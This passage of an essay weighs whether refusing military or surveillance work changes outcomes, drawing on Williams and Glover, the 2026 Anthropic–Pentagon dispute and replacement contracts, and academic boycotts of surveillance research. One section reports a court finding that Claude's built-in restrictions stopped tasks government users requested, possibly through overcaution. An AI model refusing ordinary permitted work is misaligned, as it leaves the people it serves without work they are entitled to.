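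The replacements may not be less careful. Palantir was keener on Maven than Google, but nobody has published a comparison showing whether its software led to more mistakes. While the Pentagon was looking for alternatives to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). But a supplier's statements can differ from what its contract allows.

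It is also unclear how much the careful people would achieve by staying. The best evidence for staying is the Axon ethics board's early success on facial recognition, which it achieved without resignations. But Axon disregarded the same board's vote on Taser drones and paused the project only after most members had quit. The DeepMind staff's letter also did not end Google's military contracts. Insiders have had some influence, but more often when they withheld something than when they only gave advice.

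Secrecy further weakens the arguments for staying. Manson found in her reporting on Maven that no supplier can see everything the military does with its tools in a classified setting, so an engineer who stays to prevent misuse may never learn of it.

Staying can also draw people closer to what they object to. Manson reported that Anthropic applied to enter the same Pentagon drone-swarm contest as xAI, though the Pentagon did not select it. Amodei would say this was consistent, since he told CBS News that the company was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons", only against relying on them before they were dependable and before anyone had worked out who would oversee them.

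The worry about replacements is more convincing for a whole profession than for one resignation. When one careful engineer leaves a large team, the team may hardly change. But if careful engineers always leave, or their employers always move them to other work, the remaining teams will be made up of people who rarely object. Microsoft's team for Unit 8200, which included veterans of the unit, may have been close to such a team.

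### Whether refusal helps rival states

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told a defence conference that if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon, "this country's in trouble", and that Americans "are the good guys", according to C4ISRNET's *Bezos*. Amazon was competing for defence contracts at the time. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, goes further, arguing that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the country that made their success possible.

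Critics of refusal argue that it slows only one side, because rival governments, above all China's, are building military AI with engineers who can't easily refuse. They think falling behind would be worse than the harm the objectors hope to avoid. Marcuse spoke of not wanting to "show up to a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon".

Work also accused the employees of hypocrisy. Google had opened an AI research centre in China, and he expected the Chinese military to use anything it produced, yet he had not heard the same employees complain about it. Two months later Google's staff were protesting against Dragonfly, so they were not indifferent to helping Beijing. Even if the accusation had been fair, it would have been as good a reason to close the Chinese centre as to keep working on Maven. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher on a panel at the same event, pointed out that what multinational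 companies do for the US defence industry might end up aiding other countries too.

The claim that refusal helps China is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is futile, because China gains nothing if another contractor delivers the same system on time. A critic can consistently say that refusal causes a short delay and that a short delay is dangerous, but the argument then depends on the length of the delay, which for Maven is uncertain and may have been very short.

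Contract law and procurement rules have probably slowed the Pentagon more than refusal has. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms. He found that the industry sees the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and he named both among the most significant obstacles to working with it.

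How bad it would be to fall behind depends on what the AI is used for. Michael's best example is a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. The Republic reports him saying that a human operator might not be able to make out the target in time, whereas an automatic interception in space would carry little risk. That is a good reason to allow autonomous missile defence, but it doesn't show that a supplier should accept every other lawful use. Amodei concedes that the United States may one day need fully autonomous weapons because its adversaries have them, but he says mass surveillance of Americans does nothing to help the country keep up. The government might reply that mass surveillance would catch foreign spies, but it would have to show that targeted surveillance could not.

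### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and is struggling to find work. His small children suffer because his wife has to go out to work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without those scruples who will push the research along faster. The colleague is offering George the job partly because this other man alarms him.

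Williams thus accepts nearly everything the critics say about replacement. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly, but Williams thought this advice was wrong.

Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra weapons research his rival does. Williams thought this left out the rival, who has his own aims and chooses to pursue them when George's refusal gives him the opportunity.

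Williams uses "integrity" to mean the unity between a person's deepest commitments and their actions. If George must abandon his opposition to these weapons whenever someone worse would otherwise take the job, other people's plans will determine how he lives. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and if he treated it as just an unpleasant feeling, he would already have given up that belief. Williams therefore did not mean that George should refuse in order to spare himself guilt.

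Acting with integrity doesn't show whether George's belief is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two common intuitions about integrity, that it is a relation people have to themselves and that it has some connection with acting morally. A person wholly faithful to a terrible cause might satisfy only the first.

Complicity is a separate reason to refuse. People are complicit when they knowingly contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery even if the gang could have found another driver. Their share of the blame depends on what they knew and how directly they helped. If a drone strike was wrong, an engineer who trained Maven's algorithms to recognise vehicles was more involved in it than one who worked on TensorFlow, which anyone could download. The agency worker who didn't want a job that made others' lives worse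 was appealing to complicity, whereas a pacifist who repairs an army's payroll software may worry more about integrity.

Williams thought refusal could sometimes be wrong. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives and offer to free 19 if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should. The captives are in front of him, and he knows what will happen if he refuses. An engineer deciding whether to join a targeting project is usually more like George, because both the victims and the replacement's behaviour are uncertain. But suppose an engineer discovers that a model mistakes ambulances for army trucks, and nobody else can fix it before troops start using it. That is closer to Jim's case, and resigning before fixing the error would be hard to justify.

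### Glover's reasons for doubting the excuse

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, rejected Williams's appeal to integrity but distrusted the excuse that someone else will do the work if you refuse. His 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" uses the example of a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons, as Williams did. Glover observed that if the excuse were always good, it would also cover hired killers and torturers, since someone is always willing to take such jobs.

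Glover believed that people should judge actions by their consequences, so he could not simply say that some work is forbidden. He asked instead whether the scientist really makes no difference. Part of his answer is about contributions too small to notice. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By this reasoning, an engineer who writes a small part of a surveillance system is partly responsible for any harm it does.

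This doesn't answer someone who says that a replacement would write the same code. Against that excuse Glover looked to side effects, most of which the simple model of replaceability leaves out:

- The scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have considered.
- A principled refusal slightly changes what colleagues think of the work, and leaves the refuser free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
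- A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep deceiving people, and may find it hard to confine the dishonesty to the laboratory.

The last point is a warning to anyone who joins a weapons project to obstruct it from inside, though it doesn't apply to people who argue openly for safeguards.

Glover also described "spirals", in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. Google's nine engineers may have started one when their refusal helped set off the wider protest over Maven. A spiral can also work against refusal, and Google probably found it easier to drop its exclusions because competitors had already loosened theirs. Glover admitted that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so an engineer can't rely on one.

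Glover also admitted that side effects sometimes favour taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of other work might do more good by accepting. That is nearly George's situation, and Glover and Williams disagree about it. Glover called the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's statement that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. He objected that people who follow the principle may keep their own hands clean while leaving others worse off. He thought we could admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the decision wrong.

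Glover's reasoning has a practical difficulty. If people generally believed that harmless-looking participation was acceptable, they would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior", in the words of Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of his paper. Engineers with large salaries at stake are poor judges of whether their replacements would be worse. Glover replied that ordinary people can follow subtle arguments better than critics suppose. He also thought a moral view could be correct even if it were sometimes better to keep it secret, but that reply is little help to a company that has to explain its decisions to its staff.

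### Where the two views part

Suppose everyone agreed that a researcher who refused would be replaced within a week by someone slightly less careful. In that case, Work would presumably call the refusal a mistake, and Glover would want to know how it affected colleagues. Williams would still think George was right to refuse. They disagree about whether responsibility depends on the difference one makes, and evidence about what happened to Maven couldn't settle that.

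Michael's argument is about authority, and it hardly applies to George, who never claims the right to decide what weapons his country develops. One could consistently believe that Congress should decide what the army may do and that engineers should decide what they will work on. The two beliefs conflict when people use refusal as a bargaining tool. Google's staff asked for a policy that would bind the whole company, including colleagues who were happy to work on Maven. Anthropic wanted its limits to bind the Pentagon wherever it used Claude.

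Such bargaining is easier to defend when no law addresses the practice in question. A supplier that rules out using AI to profile Americans from purchased data isn't overriding a decision by elected representatives if Congress has never decided whether agencies may do it. If Congress had debated and approved the practice, a company that was the Pentagon's only source would find it much harder to justify using that position to block it.

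CBS News reported that during the dispute, officials considered making Anthropic comply under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Michael could then have said that an act of Congress authorised the order. The company might have had to obey it, but its engineers could still have resigned.

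## How fast a replacement comes, and on what terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In the end the Pentagon replaced Anthropic rather than compelling it to drop its limits. Claude had been the only model of its kind on the military's classified networks, so the changeover is the best-documented test so far of how quickly a military can replace a leading AI supplier.

Anthropic refused as a company, rather than through individual researchers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision. There is no public sign that a staff letter or threatened resignations pushed him into it. The only role he publicly gave Anthropic's engineers was helping the Pentagon while it switched to other models. The case is therefore better evidence of a supplier's leverage than of a researcher's, which is presumably smaller.

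### What Anthropic refused, and what it kept supplying

Maven accessed Claude through Palantir's AI platform. Claude works on what computer-vision models have already found in the footage. According to CSIS, it lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. It also helps staff work out which intelligence the United States may share with allies. Without Claude, Maven could still have found targets, but analysts would have had to do much more of the work after that.

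Palantir's commercial customers can choose from several models, but users on classified networks had only Claude. US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in the war against Iran, where it was one of the main tools in Maven, according to a CNBC report cited by The Next Web (2026).

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits when it signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. But in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which let the government use a model for any lawful purpose without further limits from the supplier. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose chronology follows a later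 court opinion.

Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because the models weren't yet reliable enough. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had offered to do joint research with the Pentagon to make them reliable enough, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The limit on autonomous weapons could therefore lapse as the models improve, while lifting the limit on surveillance would require a change in the law or in Amodei's view.

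Amodei refused very little else. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and he wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. In June, Bloomberg asked him about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful US attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He said Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had been used in the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed its limits. The Google employees who asked in 2018 for a ban on all "warfare technology" would have refused most of what Anthropic was willing to sell.

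### The designation and the two courts

On 27 February, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth then announced a supply-chain-risk designation, which bars a supplier from covered defence systems. He added that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*). The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

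Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the $200 million at stake in the original agreement. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon's earlier threats contradicted each other. Officials had proposed to label Claude a security risk and also to use emergency powers to secure it as something the military needed.

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge involving a 2011 procurement law. In March she temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the Pentagon had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In late August she ruled for the company, calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI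 portal*).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that the two laws set different requirements for excluding a supplier, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other. But the judges also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

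This argument is more serious than the one about democracy. A commander needs to know that a tool will work when troops depend on it, whatever the supplier's politics. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Amodei had written that, to the company's knowledge, the two limits had never been a barrier to the armed forces' use of its models. Both statements could be true if Claude had refused requests unrelated to those limits, as language models sometimes do when they are overcautious. The passage that Deutscher quotes does not name the tasks.

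On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November.

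The lawsuits barely affected the replacement. The Pentagon kept removing Claude while Lin's order was in force because the designation under the other law still stood. Even a complete victory wouldn't oblige the military to buy from Anthropic. The courts will decide how much a company can lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms. If the Washington ruling stands, such a company risks losing other customers as well. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes this as a central complaint of the petition.

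### How long the replacement took

Most early forecasts were pessimistic. Defence officials admitted in February that replacing Claude would be very difficult, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). In March Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days, which ran out on 2 September.

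The Pentagon signed contracts with other suppliers quickly, but getting their models to work on classified networks was much slower. Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to classified use of its Grok model by 23 February, before the break with Anthropic, and OpenAI reached its deal on 27 February. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). The department was still using Claude at the end of April. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

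On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Claude. He said Maven had switched "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the department had said that it no longer used Anthropic's products. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS the same and said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

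The Pentagon missed its deadline by about four weeks on about a tenth of the work, and finished in roughly half the minimum time Saunders had estimated. Either his estimate was too high or the department found a quicker way through certification, perhaps by accepting more risk. The department hasn't said which. The unnamed source who called swapping models in Maven "simple" was partly right, because Maven moved earlier than some other systems, but the swap still took months.

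Users had a working model throughout. Amodei promised to supply Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. Google had given the Pentagon similar help when Google left Maven. A company that wanted its refusal to disrupt the Pentagon's work would have withdrawn its model and engineers immediately. Anthropic had an unusually good chance to do this because the war with Iran began within a day of the deadline.

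If Anthropic had switched Claude off on 27 February, Maven might have gone without a language model for between seven weeks and four months, most of it in wartime. Stanley's remark implies that Maven could not have switched before mid-April, and Michael's "months ago" implies that it had done so by about early July. The gap could have been shorter, because the Pentagon would surely have hurried more in an emergency and might have used its legal powers to seize the service. It is still the largest disruption that any refusal described so far could have caused, and Anthropic made a special effort to prevent it.

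The military's own procedures also caused some of the delay. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work. The dispute ended the plan for Claude, but even ChatGPT and Grok, whose makers were willing, did not arrive until 31 August.

### What users lost

In March, Reuters reporters found people across the Pentagon who did not want to give up Claude. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), their article as carried by Air Force Times, quotes a contractor who called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. An official described searching large datasets by hand in Excel, a job Claude used to do. Developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the agents they had built to sift data. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change,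 and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement.

By September the official account was very different. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and Sankar's company depends on Maven for its business, so both had an interest in what they said. But they may be right, because new models come out every few months and the ChatGPT that soldiers were using in September was newer than the Claude they had lost.

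That doesn't quite answer the question, because without the dispute the Pentagon would have had the newer versions of Claude as well, and nobody has published a comparison of those with the replacements on military work. Vincent also spoke to an official who pays for Claude at home and reported getting as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence about the models, because the official blamed the platform, GenAI.mil, which doesn't let users build agents or connect the model to their email.

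Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" and spoke of lost productivity. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a figure.

The simple replaceability model used for Maven gives a rough estimate of the loss. If everyone with access to classified AI worked at 80% of normal effectiveness from the end of February to the end of September, the loss would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 months of full use. If the replacements then stayed just 5% worse for the rest of a five-year period, the further loss would be 0.05 × 53 ≈ 2.7 months, nearly twice as much. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that even a small lasting difference in quality may matter more than the chaotic spring that drew most of the press coverage. If Michael is right about ChatGPT, that difference could even favour the Pentagon.

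Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever supplied it. The Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic's rivals before the break, and the dispute sped up those talks. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks, so the next company to refuse will be much easier to replace.

### The terms the other companies accepted

The replacements might still have come with their own limits. OpenAI published parts of its contract, and reporters have described Google's. Much less is known about xAI's, except that the company accepted the Pentagon's standard.

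| Supplier | General permission | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Control of safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic's usage terms | No mass surveillance of Americans | No fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic |
| xAI, February 2026 | "All lawful use" | No limit reported | No limit reported | Not public |
| OpenAI, February 2026, amended in March | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI |
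| Google, April 2026 | "All lawful use" | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" such weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google, which must adjust them at the government's request |

The first version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relied on existing law to restrain surveillance. Nolan reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior member of staff resigned. Chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company should not have rushed the announcement (PC Gamer's *We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday*) and apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March, three days after the agreement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on surveillance.

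The new wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. Amodei had warned about this practice, and the Pentagon accepted the wording even though it had just rejected Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance. Perhaps officials cared less about the practice than about who would decide. They may also have thought the wording didn't require them to give anything up, since OpenAI says the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and never planned any.

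The promise covers only intentional surveillance, and it opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could use to argue that whatever the law permits remains allowed. It also leaves out the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, which are the most likely to want such a tool. OpenAI says they would need a separate agreement, whose terms could differ. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to guarantee something on surveillance, but that unpublished sections might undermine it.

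The limit on weapons is weaker. OpenAI's model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause might not restrict weapons that have passed the Pentagon's review. OpenAI says its contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, but the only dated policy in the published wording is the directive itself, which appears in a sentence about testing.

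OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud, never on a device such as a drone, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This is a real technical barrier, but the Pentagon loses little by accepting it for now. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone anyway. Cloud-only supply also wouldn't prevent a weapon from staying in contact with a data centre and taking its targets from there.

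Google signed in late April. Its contract repeats the two concerns but, according to experts Nolan consulted, does not oblige the Pentagon to respect them. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* quotes a passage denying the company any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help change its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock took this to mean that Google would have to remove any filter that blocked something lawful the Pentagon wanted to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

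OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Eight weeks later Google accepted weaker terms, although both companies said they had the same red lines (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Nolan points out that Google could now argue that rejecting the Pentagon's language carried serious legal and business risks. The way Anthropic was treated had made that argument far more believable, so punishing one refusal may have weakened the terms the next company felt able to demand.

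Companies have kept more freedom to choose their projects. In February Google pulled out of the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review. OpenAI joined only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Neither decision stopped the contest, but they show that a company can sign very permissive general terms and still refuse to build a particular thing, apparently without being punished.

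So Anthropic's limit on surveillance survives in one contract, in a weaker form, and its limit on autonomous weapons survives mostly as a restatement of the Pentagon's own policy. Even the surveillance clause, the better of the two, may restrain the Pentagon very little. A limit in OpenAI's contract applies only to OpenAI's models, and the Pentagon can give an excluded job to whichever supplier has the loosest terms. When Claude was the only leading language model on the classified networks, Anthropic's limits covered every use of such a model there, which no single supplier's limits can do now.

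### What would settle the outcome

Other models replaced Claude for the ordinary work it did, including its part in targeting. Users lost some productivity during the change, but there was no known period when they had no model. There is no sign that the military carried out fewer strikes as a result.

The two uses that Anthropic refused are harder to classify, because it isn't known whether the Pentagon wanted to use a language model for either. Michael declined to promise that it never would, but that doesn't show it had a plan to. If there was no plan, the refusal didn't hold up any deployment. If there was one, Anthropic may have delayed it until a more permissive supplier took its place.

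OpenAI's surveillance clause is the strongest example of a "restricted" deployment. Anthropic's refusal had made an obscure contract term front-page news, and anger among OpenAI's own staff and customers then forced the company to renegotiate. But a clause restricts a deployment only if it changes what the user does, and the public can't see whether this one has.

The Pentagon, its contractors and the courts hold several facts that would help to decide these questions:

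- **The tasks Claude declined.** If government users had asked it to compile profiles of Americans, the limits were already restraining something before the dispute. If it had merely balked at a harmless question about explosives, they probably weren't.
- **The rest of the contracts.** The terms with xAI matter most, because a single permissive supplier is enough to get round everyone else's limits. Any later agreement between OpenAI and the National Security Agency would come next.
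- **Test results from Maven.** The Pentagon must have compared the replacements with Claude before switching, and the scores would show whether soldiers ended up with a better tool or a worse one.
- **The approvals for autonomous weapons.** A record of which designs senior officials have approved since February, and which models they use, would show whether anyone has supplied what Anthropic would not.

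## Whether academic boycotts deprive surveillance systems of anything they need

Anthropic had leverage over the Pentagon partly because nobody else could supply Claude. But academics publish most of what they make, so a surveillance company can use their ideas without asking. Universities, journals and conferences can still withhold some things, mostly help with future work, such as joint projects, datasets, space in a journal or access to graduates. In the KAIST boycott, researchers won a promise about weapons by threatening to withhold this kind of help. Boycotts over surveillance have usually faced police forces and companies that already had working systems.

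### How much surveillance draws on published research

Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images and video. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied how much of it ends up in surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers given between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. Nature published the finished study in 2025.

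Among papers cited in patents, the share that had contributed to a surveillance patent rose from half for 1990s papers to 79% for 2010s papers. The number of papers cited in patents also more than tripled, so the number that contributed to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

Six of the researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line. According to Nature Asia (2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Only 1% of the documents dealt exclusively with something else. The wording often hid this, because many authors call people "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure includes the label "person sitting" in 3-point type.

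These numbers don't show that surveillance depends on any particular paper. A patent may cite a paper only as background, and a patent for a car's pedestrian sensor could count as surveillance because its lawyers listed security cameras among the possible uses. Many patents never become products. But the numbers also leave out some uses of research, because matching papers to patents missed about a fifth of the citations and companies also use research without patenting anything.

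The most important finding for boycotts is that the work is spread widely. At 74% of institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers had contributed to surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, lists the five largest contributors as Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Illinois and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. If every vision researcher at MIT stopped work, a camera company could still use everything they had published, along with new research from the other four, and would lose only the future improvements that nobody else made.

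Birhane still wants researchers to refuse. She suggests that they exercise "the right to conscientious objection" and "collectively protest and cancel surveillance projects". Judging by her team's numbers, a very large number of researchers would have to take part.

### Joint research

In June 2018 MIT's computer science laboratory signed a five-year agreement with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, to work on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction (MIT News, *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*). The year before, Human Rights Watch had reported that iFlytek supplied voice-identification systems to police in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Reporters found no evidence that American universities had directly helped create iFlytek's technology or intended their work for Xinjiang (Taipei Times,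 2019).

MIT ended the agreement in February 2020. The Washington Times (2020) attributed this to a review under tighter rules on money from Chinese companies, and noted that some students and staff had opposed the relationship. But the US government had already put iFlytek on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang, along with SenseTime, a face-recognition company that also had a research alliance with MIT. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company* (2019) reported that the university then promised to review its relationships with every organisation on the list.

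iFlytek lost some expert colleagues and a prestigious name. The Xinjiang police kept their voice systems, which they had bought before MIT signed anything. The blacklist was potentially a more serious loss than MIT, because it restricted the companies' access to American components. Even so, SenseTime raised about $740 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in December 2021.

Other Western universities kept working with Chinese institutes that had similar connections. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, reviewed such collaborations between 2020 and 2025. One example is medical imaging research by Stanford and SAIRI, a Chinese institute that partners with iFlytek, SenseTime and the police ministry. The group warns that the techniques could be extended to identify and monitor people on a large scale. That may be true, but it is also true of much of computer vision, and a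 boycott broad enough to cover this project would also have to cover a good deal of other medical research.

Similar disputes over Israel have divided campuses since the war in Gaza began. In June 2025 Trinity College Dublin's board voted to enter no new institutional agreements with Israeli universities, but to let existing ones continue until they expire. That summer Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, reported that laboratories at MIT were doing weapons and surveillance research for Israel's defence ministry, including work on controlling swarms of drones. If MIT refused this work, it would lose the ministry's funding and the ministry would lose a good laboratory, but Israel has several of its own. No Israeli surveillance system is publicly known to have stalled because a foreign university withdrew.

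### Retractions

Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has spent years trying to keep research on Chinese minorities out of scientific journals. He reviewed 529 papers on forensic genetics in China, published between 2011 and 2018, and found that as many as half involved the police or the justice system (South China Morning Post, *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*). About 22% concerned Uyghurs, who make up less than 1% of China's population. Many of these papers describe genetic markers that can identify a person or indicate ancestry. Moreau asks journals whether the people who gave blood could have refused, and presses for a retraction if the answer is unconvincing.

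By early 2024 Moreau had won 30 retractions, out of more than a hundred papers that he and his group had questioned. At least 70 had been under investigation for over two years, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*. Eighteen of the retractions came from the Wiley journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*. Moreau first complained to its editor in March 2021, The Independent reported. Eight of the journal's 25 board members resigned that summer, a protest that The Intercept (2021) described as the first on this scale over such research. The journal retracted the 18 papers together in February 2024, two and a half years after the resignations.

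Retractions have continued since. In June 2024 *Scientific Reports* retracted a study of four ethnic groups in Xinjiang after learning that a police officer may have been on the team that took the participants' blood, according to the *Retraction Note* (2024) on Zhan, Adnan and colleagues' study. The journal had removed the participants' genetic data in 2022 but left the paper in place. In November 2025 another journal retracted a study of Uyghur identification markers, about two years after receiving a complaint. The publisher could not establish whether the research had needed ethical approval in Denmark, according to *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025).

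Moreau has changed academic practice. MDPI rejected his complaints about seven papers, but in 2021 it began requiring extra scrutiny of studies of vulnerable groups. Springer Nature told its editors to take more care over consent, and Elsevier started work on guidelines for facial-recognition research, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution*. But these rules mostly concern how researchers obtain their data, so editors could still accept a paper on telling Uyghurs from other people if its consent forms were in order.

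In 2018 another Wiley journal published a method for distinguishing Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces, based on photographs of 300 students. The method was 78% accurate when it used the best region of the face. When critics objected, Wiley replied that facial recognition "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". The journal investigated and issued an expression of concern, but did not retract the paper. Curtin University in Australia, where one co-author had worked, later found that he had not obtained informed consent or the required ethical approval, and Wiley agreed to review the matter again. By then he had moved to a leading Chinese university.

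The Chinese police did not need the paper. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that they already used cameras that alerted them to anyone who looked Uyghur, and that Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision had all offered such technology. Companies that large could probably learn little from 300 posed portraits.

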